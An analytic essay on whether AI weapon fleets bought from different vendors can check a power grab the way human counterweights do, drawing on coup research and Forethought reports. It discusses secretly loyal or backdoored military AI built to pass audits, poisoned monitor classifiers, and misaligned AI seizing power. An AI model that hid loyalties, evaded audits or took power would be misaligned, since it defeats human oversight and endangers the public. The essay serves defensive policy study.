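# Whether AI forces can check each other without rival human principals

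## What counterbalancing is and what automation changes

Counterbalancing is the practice of dividing a state's armed power among forces with separate chains of command, so that one force can resist a coup by another. A familiar example is an army and a palace guard. The army answers to the defence ministry, while the guard has its own commander and barracks near the capital and reports separately to the ruler, so it can defend the palace if the generals send tanks. In Hamilton College's 2020 interview *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says such a guard is useful because it reports to the regime independently of the military and has access to the places that plotters have to take.

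Some proposals for automated militaries apply counterbalancing to machines. For example, a state might have two fleets of armed drones, with one company building the aircraft, software and AI model for fleet A and a competitor building everything for fleet B. A flaw or hidden instruction in one fleet need not then appear in the other. If both fleets take their orders from a single office, such as the president's, the state again has two forces on paper. It is much less clear that they balance each other, since nobody outside that office commands either fleet.

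These two pairs illustrate most of the terms needed here. A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to take control of the state, as when the generals move against the ruler. A *self-coup* is the illegal seizure of further power by a leader who already holds office, as when the president sends fleet A to shut the legislature. De Bruin defines a coup as an overt and illegal attempt by elites to overthrow a sitting executive, which excludes the president's move and is one reason to keep two words. A *counterweight* is the added force in a counterbalancing arrangement, such as the palace guard. *AI forces*, such as the drone fleets, are weapons, robots or command software that act on orders with few or no human soldiers in between. A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions an agent, human or machine, is supposed to carry out. The *tasking authority* is the principal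 who gives an AI force its orders when it is in use, here the president's office. *Vendors*, here the two companies, develop or supply the systems.

Rulers have had good reason to want counterweights. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts fifty-five coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. In his account of how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stopped the coups, a counterweight must be a real military force, large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight disloyal units around the regime's key sites, though it need not match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. It should also report to the leader by some route other than the defence ministry.

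In the 1970s Saudi planners sent the regular army to new military cities on the country's periphery and put most of the larger National Guard units in garrisons around the capital, so that guardsmen stood between the capital and the army. The army also recruited heavily from the Hejaz, while the Guard recruited from tribes of the Nejd, the traditional heartland. In Iraq the Republican Guard was a single brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980, and it took no part in the opening invasion. When the regime finally committed the brigade to the fight for Khorramshahr, it sent one unit back to Baghdad to keep protecting the regime.

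Powell (2017) writes that leaders want "mutually suspicious" military organisations. Using two vendors does not obviously create that suspicion. Fleets A and B differ in code, hardware and weak points, whereas the Saudi army and the National Guard were made up of different people, with their own commanders, recruits and garrisons.

### What automation removes

An order to seize a ministry needs many people to carry it out. A general briefs colonels, the colonels brief company commanders, drivers start the vehicles, and finally a private has to point a rifle at the guards on the door. Anyone in this chain can refuse, stall, warn somebody or change sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the most detailed treatment of the subject so far, emphasizes this dependence. It argues that mature democracies rarely see even attempted military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions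 and expect other soldiers to do the same.

Plotters can get past this check without winning over most soldiers. Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, when those battalions could keep the other forces from intervening. So a plot needs a small number of soldiers to help and a much larger number to stand aside. A counterweight makes the second condition harder to meet, because it puts an organised body of armed people near the palace who may well resist.

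The need for obedient people also limits the size of a force that a ruler can trust. Quinlivan notes that ordinary policing in the United States takes a little over 2 officers per 1,000 inhabitants, while forcibly keeping order in an internal conflict, as in Ulster, may take as many as 20. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the ruling Assad family belonged, made up 12 per cent of the population, or 120 people in every 1,000. Men aged 20 to 39 were about 11.4 per cent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 120 × 0.114, or 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants, which is still short of 20. A ruler's own kin could supply far fewer. The al-Saud family was about 0.2 per cent of the Saudi population, and Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's. Rulers who wanted a large army therefore had to recruit well beyond the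 people they trusted, and then worry about the recruits' loyalty.

With enough capable machines that sum stops mattering. The president in the drone case needs aircraft, and orders that the aircraft will accept.

Which orders the drones accept depends on their design. In the simplest design, authentication replaces consent. The software confirms that an order comes from an authorised source in the proper form, and the drones carry it out. This would stop a forged order but not a genuine order to do something illegal. Forethought observes that today's military AI systems simply follow instructions, and that human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. Removing the operators therefore removes the legal check, unless the designers replace it. Forethought describes how they might fail to do so in a scenario where the military buys robots in a hurry as tension with a rival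 power rises, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

Automation also changes the role of the forces that stand by during a coup, and this seems to matter more for counterbalancing. When the army moves, the commander of a human guard learns of it and has to decide whether to intervene, so plotters must bribe, threaten or deceive the commander in advance to keep the guard in barracks. Fleet B stays in its hangars until it receives an order. A president who uses fleet A to close the legislature therefore has nobody in fleet B to win over and can keep it out of the way by giving it no orders.

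People still have to arm and repair an AI force's drones, maintain its network and hold its credentials, and they can refuse too. How much of a check remains depends on how many of them there are and whether they would know what they were helping with. There is pressure to reduce their number. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and even to see holding back as irresponsible. It also asks whether systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave any room for the kind of disobedience that humans are capable of.

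### The argument in four lines

The case against relying on vendor diversity as a counterweight runs as follows.

1. A second force checks a seizure of power only if someone who controls it has a reason to resist and the means to do so.
2. An AI force supplies no such reason itself.
3. Buying from different vendors gives no other person control of the force.
4. So AI forces from different vendors, tasked by one authority, do not check that authority.

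"Someone who controls it" has to include both the guard's commander and a gunner who can decline to fire, since the gunner controls the gun. The argument also makes an obvious but unstated assumption that the tasking authority has no reason to resist its own seizure of power. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

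The conclusion that a second vendor cannot substitute for a second commander applies only to a seizure of power by the tasking authority. It leaves open whether two vendors help against somebody else. Forethought recommends several providers to limit the damage from a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent principal, so that if one provider has subverted its products, those products alone should not be enough for a coup. To keep one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons, Forethought separately proposes that different weapons report to different people, or that large groups of them act only on orders that several people have approved. The four lines above are consistent with both measures.

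Premise 1 is that a counterweight needs someone willing and able to resist. It would be false if a second force stopped coups just by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, whatever the people in that force wanted. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) do describe counterbalancing as a strategy to raise barriers to coordination, but De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, finds that it works mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist.

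Premise 2, that the AI force brings no reason of its own, would fail if the systems reliably refused unlawful orders even from the tasking authority. That would be difficult under current policy and even harder with current technology. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. But governments present human control as the core of responsible military AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* points out that a machine able to refuse its commander's orders conflicts with that position.

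Premise 3, that a change of vendor puts nobody new in control, would fail if a vendor kept hold of something that its fleet needed to run and the authority could not quickly replace. Some advice to governments would make such dependence less likely. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) urges states to build systems in which they can swap one supplier's model for another's while preserving continuity of policy and human authority. It recommends translating every model's output into a common format before it reaches the command layer, and keeping red lines and authorisation thresholds in the state's own software so that they do not depend solely on the vendor's. These are sensible precautions against a supplier that fails or makes demands, but they also mean that each additional vendor makes the others easier to dismiss. The tasking authority is therefore stronger than it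 would be with a single indispensable supplier.

### Military AI in late 2026

The weapons that already act without a human decision on each shot do narrow jobs. In a 2026 paper addressed to the US Congress, the advocacy group ARI lists the Phalanx gun system, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air and missile defence and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target. States have fielded such systems for decades, and the older ones, such as Aegis and Patriot, run on fixed rules that engineers can trace afterwards. Machine learning is now spreading into weapons. Russia's Lancet drone uses an Nvidia computing module to track targets autonomously, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also describes Replicator, a US programme meant to field thousands of autonomous drones, each far cheaper than a conventional aircraft.

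In headquarters, AI mostly sorts information and advises. The Pentagon's Project Maven, launched in 2017, runs machine learning over drone footage to flag objects of interest, and humans decide what to do about them. By March 2026 news organisations were reporting that US forces had used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven system in the war with Iran. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026) lists the reported tasks as intelligence assessments, strike planning and gaming out battlefield situations, and this work continued into a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over what the model is allowed to do.

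Automation could considerably weaken the soldiers' check even while soldiers still make the final decision. ARI argues that short decision windows and the habit of trusting the machine turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and it wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal engagement. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a target looks wrong, but it is hardly enough to work out that an order is part of a self-coup.

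Still, nothing on this list could carry out a coup. A Phalanx gun cannot occupy a ministry, and Quinlivan stresses that the contest around a capital is almost inherently one between ground forces. A force that could seize and hold a capital without soldiers remains a projection. Forethought's scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, together with robots that fully replace infantry. Forethought described such AI as far beyond what existed in April 2025, but reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. A few battalions' worth of machines could become dangerous before an army had automated all its units.

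## Why a second human force resists a coup

According to premise 1, a counterweight needs someone willing and able to resist. Whether that is true depends on why counterweights work. Political scientists offer two explanations, and only the first clearly supports the premise. The incentive explanation is that members of a separate force have reasons to fight a coup because they have their own budget, status and commanders to protect. The coordination explanation is that plotters find it harder to coordinate several forces than to control one, whatever the members of those forces want. A separate human force, such as a palace guard, provides both the incentive to resist and the coordination problem, so the distinction matters little in practice. It matters much more for a second drone fleet, which is separate from the first but has no career or pension to protect.

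### What the guard stands to lose

Suppose generals plan to remove the president and want the palace guard's help. They can promise the guard's commander that the unit will keep its barracks, pay and weapons, but the commander has good reason not to believe them. Once the generals hold power, an armed unit outside their command, with close ties to the old ruler, is a danger to them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, the ousted leader may use such a force to start a rebellion, or the new rulers may disband it. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, because both sides might prefer a deal but the generals cannot bind themselves to keep their half of it.

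During the Venezuelan crisis of 2019, De Bruin wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that successful plotters are likely to abolish counterweights or put them under the military's command. Even guardsmen who care nothing for the president therefore have a reason to resist a coup. She also notes that rulers often recruit and promote guardsmen for their loyalty, so in practice self-interest and loyalty are mixed.

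### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

The coordination explanation is that a second force makes a coup harder to plot. Officers in one army meet all the time, so a few of them can sound each other out without attracting attention. The heads of the army and the guard rarely meet, so a private dinner between them might alarm the ruler. Plotters may then have to act without an agreement and publicly claim support that nobody has promised them.

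Such a claim can be effective. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why some attempts succeed. According to Lawfare, the book compares three ways of thinking about a coup. If a coup is a battle, the stronger side wins. If it is an election, soldiers back the side they prefer and the more popular side wins. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer tries to end up on the same side as the others because being on the losing side can mean prison or death.

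In a coordination game, each officer's choice depends on his guess about everyone else's guess. A successful plotter bluffs senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Officers who believe the bluff join, which makes it true. This would help explain why Singh finds a strong correlation between the plotters' rank and their success, since a general who announces that the army has taken over is easier to believe than a sergeant. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the ground find it very hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed.

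The same mechanism can defeat a coup. Singh's case studies are seven coups in Ghana and the August 1991 attempt by Soviet hardliners to take over from Mikhail Gorbachev. War on the Rocks recounts how Boris Yeltsin and his allies spread the story that the Soviet plotters were decrepit old generals whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to believe it too. Almost certain that their troops would disobey, they cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

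*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* presents a formal model that adds a reason why such beliefs can last. In the model, officers want to join a coup only if others do. When the regime survives an early attempt, everyone learns that it is fairly strong. Officers may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to. The model also has other equilibria, so surviving one attempt does not guarantee that there will be no more.

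Both explanations can be true at once, as a small example shows. Suppose the guard's commander believes the coup will succeed with probability p. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to the commander, and being on the losing side is worth 0. Joining the coup is then worth 10p and resisting is worth 10(1 − p), so the commander joins if p is above one half. Now suppose the new rulers would break up the guard even if it had helped them, so that joining a successful coup is worth only 4. The commander then joins only if 4p is greater than 10(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 0.71.

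The numbers are invented, and a real commander's choice would itself change p, but they illustrate a limit on the incentive explanation. A commander with an interest in the regime's survival is harder to win over, yet this one still joins at p = 0.9. A plotter who makes the coup look likely enough to succeed can bring over a force that would have preferred to resist.

### What De Bruin found

De Bruin investigated whether and how counterbalancing prevents coups. Many earlier studies had looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra forces helped them do so. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, describes how she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, press stories and the memoirs of coup participants, to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She recorded who supervised each force,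 who staffed it, what equipment it had and where it was deployed. These details help distinguish counterweights from the many other armed organisations outside the army. Border police 500 kilometres from the capital, for example, may have their own minister and budget but are too far away to do much during a coup.

In the 2018 article, De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. She later wrote in Good Authority that attempts fail almost twice as often when a ruler has at least three security forces as when the forces are more consolidated. Since no failure rate can exceed 100 per cent, attempts against the more consolidated regimes can fail at most slightly more than half the time. The difference in failure rates alone cannot show that the extra forces caused the failures, because countries that build them may differ in other ways. De Bruin checked whether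 stronger militaries account for the pattern. The Strategy Bridge reports that she found military strength only weakly correlated with coup success and with counterbalancing.

De Bruin could not determine from her statistics alone which explanation was right, because each predicts that more coups will fail. She therefore examined sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. If coordination were the main obstacle, plotters should fail because they have trouble recruiting and communicating across forces. If incentives were the main obstacle, members of the other force should understand what is happening and fight or threaten to fight. She finds that commitment problems, including the threat of resistance, played a much more prominent part than coordination problems.

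I would put less weight on this finding than on the statistical one.

Sixteen attempts are a small sample, and accounts of a coup often come from participants who had reasons to present themselves as loyal or farsighted. The two mechanisms are also hard to separate in a real case, because a threat of resistance is one reason other officers doubt that a coup will succeed. Still, these attempts are the most direct evidence available on premise 1, and they favour it.

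More forces also mean more chances that somebody resists, as De Bruin points out about Venezuela. To use invented figures again, if each force had a 30 per cent chance of resisting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three would resist is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This increase depends on the forces acting independently. If they always did the same thing, the chance would stay at 30 per cent however many the ruler created.

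### Studies that point to coordination or to access

Other researchers treat coordination as the main explanation. Albrecht and Eibl study the Middle East and North Africa and separate coups by elite officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers. They find that counterbalancing and a higher share of spending on defence do more to prevent coups by elite officers, while higher social spending reduces the risk of coups by combat officers. The result for elite officers fits the coordination explanation rather well, because a senior plotter needs the cooperation of other senior people, some of whom now command a different organisation. But it also fits the incentive explanation, because those other commanders have the most to lose from a change of ruler. A correlation between extra forces and fewer coups cannot show which consideration moved them.

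*Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which uses a global sample from 1961 to 2000, also predicts that counterbalancing works by making plots harder to organise, and reports that it is effective. It disagrees with De Bruin partly over whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts, since she finds no reduction in their number. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, reviewing her book, writes that his own research has also left him unimpressed by counterbalancing's power to prevent coups. He would have liked to see how her results on coup success change with other measures of counterbalancing, a fair request, since studies that count forces differently reach different answers.

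A third mechanism is physical protection of the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, collected data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Capturing the leader significantly raises the likelihood that a coup succeeds, and a presidential guard that is stationed near the leader and independent of the regular military substantially lowers the likelihood of capture. This fits Singh's account, since a president who is still free can go on the radio and contradict the plotters. It also means that part of a guard's value comes from physically blocking access to the leader. The guards still have to be willing to do this, but a good lock, which has no interests, would provide some of the same benefit.

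### The costs of a second force

Counterbalancing can provoke the coup it is supposed to defeat. De Bruin finds that creating a new security force increases the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers tend to dislike a new organisation that competes with them for money and recruits, and they may prefer to act before it is ready. She acknowledges that her data cannot rule out another explanation, which is that rulers who already fear a coup are more likely both to build a counterweight and to face an attempt.

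The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force created. When De Bruin divides the data by type, new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police show no statistically significant relationship with it. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba, the successes, created paramilitary police, and Mali, a failure, created a popular militia. But in Ghana, also a failure, Kwame Nkrumah had built a presidential guard.

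Coup attempts in general are not especially likely to escalate into civil war, but an armed counterweight makes that more likely. De Bruin compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. If a counterweight works by resisting, this risk is hard to avoid, because a force that will fight the plotters may keep fighting when neither side wins quickly. Some rulers may accept the risk. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues that policies that make civil war more likely can improve a leader's chance of staying in power, with the capital stable while the countryside falls into chaos.

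The rivalry can also turn against the ruler. In Tunisia, competition with the police had alienated the army from President Ben Ali, and during the uprising of 2010–2011 army officers were unwilling to use force against civilians to keep him in office. The police could not keep him there alone, and the regime fell. A separate force develops its own interests, which do not always match those of the person who created it.

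### Kenya in 1982 and Niger in 2023

On 1 August 1982 junior members of the Kenya Air Force seized air bases near Nairobi and the national radio station, and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. Army troops and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, put down the rebellion within about a day. Moi then disbanded the air force.

The people who controlled the resisting forces had much to lose if the coup succeeded. Senior army officers held their positions under Moi, and a government of junior airmen had no obvious reason to keep them. The General Service Unit belonged to the police, so new military rulers might absorb it or break it up, the usual danger for a counterweight. The Strategy Bridge lists Moi's Kenya among the cases in De Bruin's book where counterbalancing affected the outcome.

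The case is not clean, because much of the resistance came from the army, which was a separate service with its own commanders but not a counterweight outside the armed forces. Singh's account also fits. The airmen held the radio station, the classic place for making a coup's success seem a fact, but they were of low rank, and their claim to have taken over the country was probably not very convincing to a general who could check it by telephone.

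In Niger, the presidential guard, which served as a counterweight to the army, led the coup. On 26 July 2023 its soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, soon became head of the new junta. The army could have resisted, since it had a separate chain of command under its own chief of staff and far more troops than the guard. Instead, on 27 July the army command declared its support for the coup, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces.

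Tchiani's stake was fairly clear, if press reports at the time were right that Bazoum was about to dismiss him. The army's stake is harder to establish. It would be circular to infer from the army's inaction that it had no interest in acting, and then count the case as support for the incentive explanation. De Bruin's version avoids this because it specifies the threat in advance, namely that the new rulers will disband or subordinate the other force. An army coup threatens a presidential guard in this way, but a coup by a guard of limited size hardly threatens the army, since the new rulers will need it to hold the country. On that reasoning, the army had relatively little to lose by going along, so we would not expect it to fight.

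The guard had also captured the president at the start, so an assault might have killed the man the army was trying to save. His capture had already made the coup more likely to succeed, and officers who wanted to be on the winning side could see that. The army's choice is therefore consistent with either explanation, and its public statement does not settle the matter.

ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) reports that Major General Prince C. Johnson III, the Liberian chief of staff, urged West African governments the day after the coup to limit the power of guards with direct control over the commander-in-chief. Kwen, in *How Trusted Presidential Guards Topple Bazoum, Bongo*, compares Niger with Gabon, where the guard removed President Ali Bongo a month later, and criticises heads of state who promote trusted aides and demand personal loyalty above loyalty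 to the state. An aide's personal loyalty can fail, and by then the aide commands several hundred armed soldiers close to the president.

### What carries over to machines

If coordination were the whole explanation, two AI forces might still help, because anyone who wanted to use both would have to gain control of both. That is a real obstacle for a colonel with access only to fleet A. In the human cases, however, the difficulty is bringing together commanders who cannot safely talk to each other, and a president whose office commands both fleets has nobody to bring together. In the earlier arithmetic, this means the two fleets' chances of resisting are not independent, and the second fleet adds no protection.

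The uncertainty that Singh describes would also shrink. The Soviet plotters called off their attack because they expected their troops to disobey. If they had commanded drones that accepted any properly authenticated order, Yeltsin's rumours about deserting soldiers would have given them much less reason to stop. People elsewhere in the state would still be guessing who would win, but the drones would follow orders whoever seemed likely to win.

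The physical barrier carries over best to AI forces. Armed robots around a palace could make a president harder to capture, even if the robots have no stake in the outcome. The president controls the robots and has a reason to resist, so this is not a counterexample to premise 1. The robots offer no protection when the president is the one seizing power.

The incentive to resist a coup carries over to AI forces only through the people who control them. De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and she excludes self-coups, so applying her result to a president with two drone fleets is an extrapolation. If it holds there, someone other than the president must be able to command fleet B, or withhold something it needs, and must expect to lose if the president succeeds. A separate commander who doesn't expect to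 lose may not be enough. An official who holds the codes for fleet B, but would keep the same post and pension whoever won, is in a position closer to that of Niger's army than to that of a palace guard facing rebel generals.

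## Whom the balance is meant to stop

Historical counterbalancing protected rulers from their own forces. The Saudi National Guard, for example, stood between the capital and the army. Nobody designed these arrangements to protect a legislature, the courts or the public from the ruler. Divided forces have sometimes restrained a ruler anyway, as in Tunisia.

Whether drone fleets A and B balance each other depends on who is trying to seize power. It could be one of the vendors, someone who has broken into a fleet's software, a commander below the president, the president, or the AI systems themselves. A second vendor helps against only some of these.

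### A vendor with a secret loyalty

Suppose the chief executive of fleet A's vendor wants to take over the country. The company has no authority to command the drones once the military owns them, so the executive needs them to look obedient until the day of the coup. The drones would then have a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies as narrow or broad. A narrow one might have one trigger and one planned action, so that on a certain signal the drones stop accepting orders from headquarters and surround the parliament. With a broad one, the AI would work for the executive all the time and choose its own methods.

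Forethought's 2025 report describes how such a loyalty could reach a weapon. The executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that obey him openly, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation builds the loyalty into its successor, until one designs military systems. Auditors who examine the finished drone may be too late, because by then the loyal systems could have put great effort into passing the tests.

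In April 2025 the report judged that it would still be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Kwon and colleagues have since reported, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, that proof-of-concept versions are already possible in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These versions evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A military buyer could insist on inspecting the training data and the model's internals as well, so the result does not show that a vendor could hide a secret loyalty in a weapon.

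Buying from several vendors protects against an arms manufacturer using its own weapons to seize power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host asks whether this has ever happened. Davidson knows of no case and suggests two reasons. The manufacturers would need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and they would have to collude, because armies buy from several companies. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, which leaves the number of suppliers as the main safeguard.

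In their Forethought report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call their proposal for several providers "balance of production". They add that having several manufacturers gives no protection if all of them rely on one AI project. For example, three companies might build drones with different engines and radios but use the same AI model to write the flight software. Anyone who had subverted that model might then control all three companies' drones. The report therefore also recommends that several AI projects supply the AI that designs and pilots the weapons.

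That may be hard to arrange. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as training costs rise, and one project with a long lead could become both the military's main supplier and the only organisation able to vet the systems it supplied. Davidson says the plotters could have difficulty too, because a real military would run hundreds of specialised AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company whose model helped design these systems might find it very hard to keep them all under one person's control, especially if the contractors checked the designs.

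The protection also depends on somebody using the loyal forces. Davidson says that a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of the military AI if the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Fleet B offers no protection if it stays in its hangars while fleet A surrounds the parliament. Against a treacherous vendor, however, the president has a strong reason to send fleet B. Someone who controls the second force then has the motive and the means to resist, as premise 1 requires, provided the plotters have not already captured the president or cut the link to fleet B.

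### An intruder in one system

Suppose that a foreign intelligence service breaks into the software that controls fleet A. If fleet B runs different code, the same flaw will not give the intruders access, and they will have to find another. Forethought worries that military systems will be too similar for this protection to work. If AI from a single project designs most of them in a hurry, it may reuse the same techniques and software, so a few vulnerabilities could expose the majority. Separate vendors who use separate AI projects avoid at least some of this risk.

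Running different code on each fleet gives less protection against an attacker whose cyber capabilities are far ahead of everyone else's. Forethought argues that such an attacker might find many vulnerabilities in many kinds of systems at once, and could disable some and seize others. An attacker who can fly one fleet needs only to ground the other, which is probably easier than flying it. Forethought's main rule against hacking is to use powerful AI to strengthen the defences of critical systems before such capabilities spread, with several people monitoring how the AI is used.

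An intruder might also take control of both fleets without changing the vendors' code, by stealing the credentials of the president's office. Both fleets accept authenticated orders from that office, so the intruder's orders would look genuine. This attack requires no flaw in either vendor's product, and adding a third or fourth vendor would not help.

The categories of intruder and treacherous vendor overlap. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who corrupt a model's training data, who might be foreign hackers, company employees, a misaligned AI system or some combination. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) says that a secretly loyal AI may be hiding its loyalty from its developer as well as from others. An honest vendor can therefore unknowingly sell a subverted fleet.

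Attackers can also target monitoring software. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026), who found that 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs. The classifier's ordinary performance suffered so little that testers who were trying to break it did not notice. If both fleets used the same monitor, an attacker might need to corrupt only that monitor. Separate vendors remain useful as long as they do not share such components, because an attacker who reaches one company's training process gets only that company's systems.

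### A subordinate commander

A general who turns fleet A on the president is the closest equivalent to the coups that counterbalancing was meant to stop. The president can order fleet B to resist, unless the general also commands it.

In this case, the protection comes from dividing command, and buying from two vendors does that only if the military happens to give each vendor's fleet to a different officer. If the general commands drones from both companies, all of them will follow the general's orders. If one company built both fleets but they have separate commanders, the president still has a fleet to send.

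An AI force might even serve a president better than a human counterweight would. Niger's army declared its support for the plotters. Drones that follow any authenticated order would keep defending the president as long as the president's office could reach them and its orders outranked the general's.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagines admirals who each persuade their robot soldiers to be loyal to them. Davidson replies that the people who buy the systems and set up the software are probably better placed to do this than officers who direct operations. Using a second vendor does little to stop a technician who installs the software on both fleets. It would help more if a different team installed and maintained the software on each fleet.

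### The tasking authority

A second vendor does not help when the president's office itself seizes power, because fleet B obeys the president. The president can use fleet B against a vendor or a general for the same reason.

Forethought's concern about a president is singular loyalty, an AI system's open obedience to one leader or small group above law and office. Davidson thinks this is technically much easier to achieve than secret loyalty. A company that plants a secret loyalty has to keep it hidden for years, and a testing method invented five years later could expose it in a stored copy of the model. A president doesn't need secrecy and can demand obedience in public, defending it as the ordinary chain of command. Davidson believes that an army of such systems would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which limits the president's control of the military, but he is not confident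 that the literal text forbids one.

The military could write the same requirement into both vendors' contracts. Inspectors might then examine fleets A and B, find no hidden code in either, and correctly report that both work as specified. One vendor might refuse the contract, but a competitor might take it.

Even a person who controlled fleet B and wanted to resist might not know when to do so. Davidson's main example of a self-coup is Venezuela, which he describes as a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century that had become authoritarian by 2020, with no clear moment of change. He expects that a president with a robot army would use no more force than necessary. The president might have drones clear a protest and send everyone home, then ignore a court ruling or two and dismiss the officials who object, without giving any order that looks much like a military coup.

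Forethought's list of proposed rules pairs each rule with the route to a coup that it should block. The rule against relying on a single provider is meant to block secret loyalties. A separate rule on distributed command addresses a flawed command structure, in which all the systems obey one person. Forethought therefore does not offer balance of production among providers as a remedy for one-person command. A government could follow the first rule perfectly, with five vendors and five unrelated AI models, and still leave the president in command of everything.

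### AI systems with aims of their own

The AI systems themselves might also try to seize power. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines misalignment as a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviating from what its developers or deployers intended. It argues that a misaligned model working inside a government agency can pose the same risk as a disloyal employee, and that agencies have not yet adapted their programmes for detecting such employees. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes loyalties that someone deliberately inserts from hidden aims that arise by accident, for instance when a model misinterprets a concept.

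Using several vendors probably helps here, but how much depends on the accident. If something peculiar to fleet A's training gave its AI a strange aim, fleet B's AI is unlikely to share it, and the president can use fleet B against fleet A. But some mistakes could recur wherever companies train their models in similar ways. Filan points out that the leading companies' models share a basic architecture, the transformer, and that employees move between the companies. He sees this as a protection because it makes it harder for one company to hide a plot or get far ahead. It might also put the same mistake into both fleets without anyone coordinating it, whereas planting the same secret loyalty in both would require two executives to agree.

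This threat can combine with a self-coup. Forethought describes leaders who seize power with AI systems they wrongly believe to be loyal, and who rule only until the systems take power themselves. Filan suggests that this fear should deter plotters, because anyone able to build a secretly loyal AI has to wonder whether it is really loyal to them. Davidson is mostly unconvinced. A company that has decided to deploy a model has already accepted some risk of misalignment, and he sees no obvious reason why training the model to serve the executive would add much. He concedes that a plotter might have to deploy the AI in the military faster than a cautious company would, and that worries about misalignment could make the plotter hesitate.

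Forethought also recommends a human-controlled remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it works even if the neural network has learned the wrong behaviour. This would be useful with one vendor or with five. However, if only the president's office holds the switch, it can't stop the president from seizing power, though it can stop the other seizures discussed here.

### A numerical example

Nobody knows how likely any of these events is. Asked about the United States, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He then wondered whether to add the chance of a coup by a company to the chance of one by the executive. A small example adds the two chances using invented figures.

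Suppose each vendor's systems have a 5 per cent chance of being subverted, the tasking authority has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and all these events are independent. With one vendor, the country is safe only if neither event happens, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. The risk is therefore 9.75 per cent.

If three vendors each supply a third of the force and a coup needs two of the three fleets, the chance that exactly two are subverted is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.0071. The chance that all three are is 0.05³, or about 0.0001. The combined chance is roughly 0.7 per cent, down from 5 per cent with a single vendor. The tasking authority commands all three fleets, so its 5 per cent risk does not change. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99275, or about 5.7 per cent.

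| Arrangement | Risk through vendors | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 9.75% |
| Three vendors, a coup needs two | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Five vendors, a coup needs three | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Three vendors, a coup needs only one | 14.3% | 18.5% |
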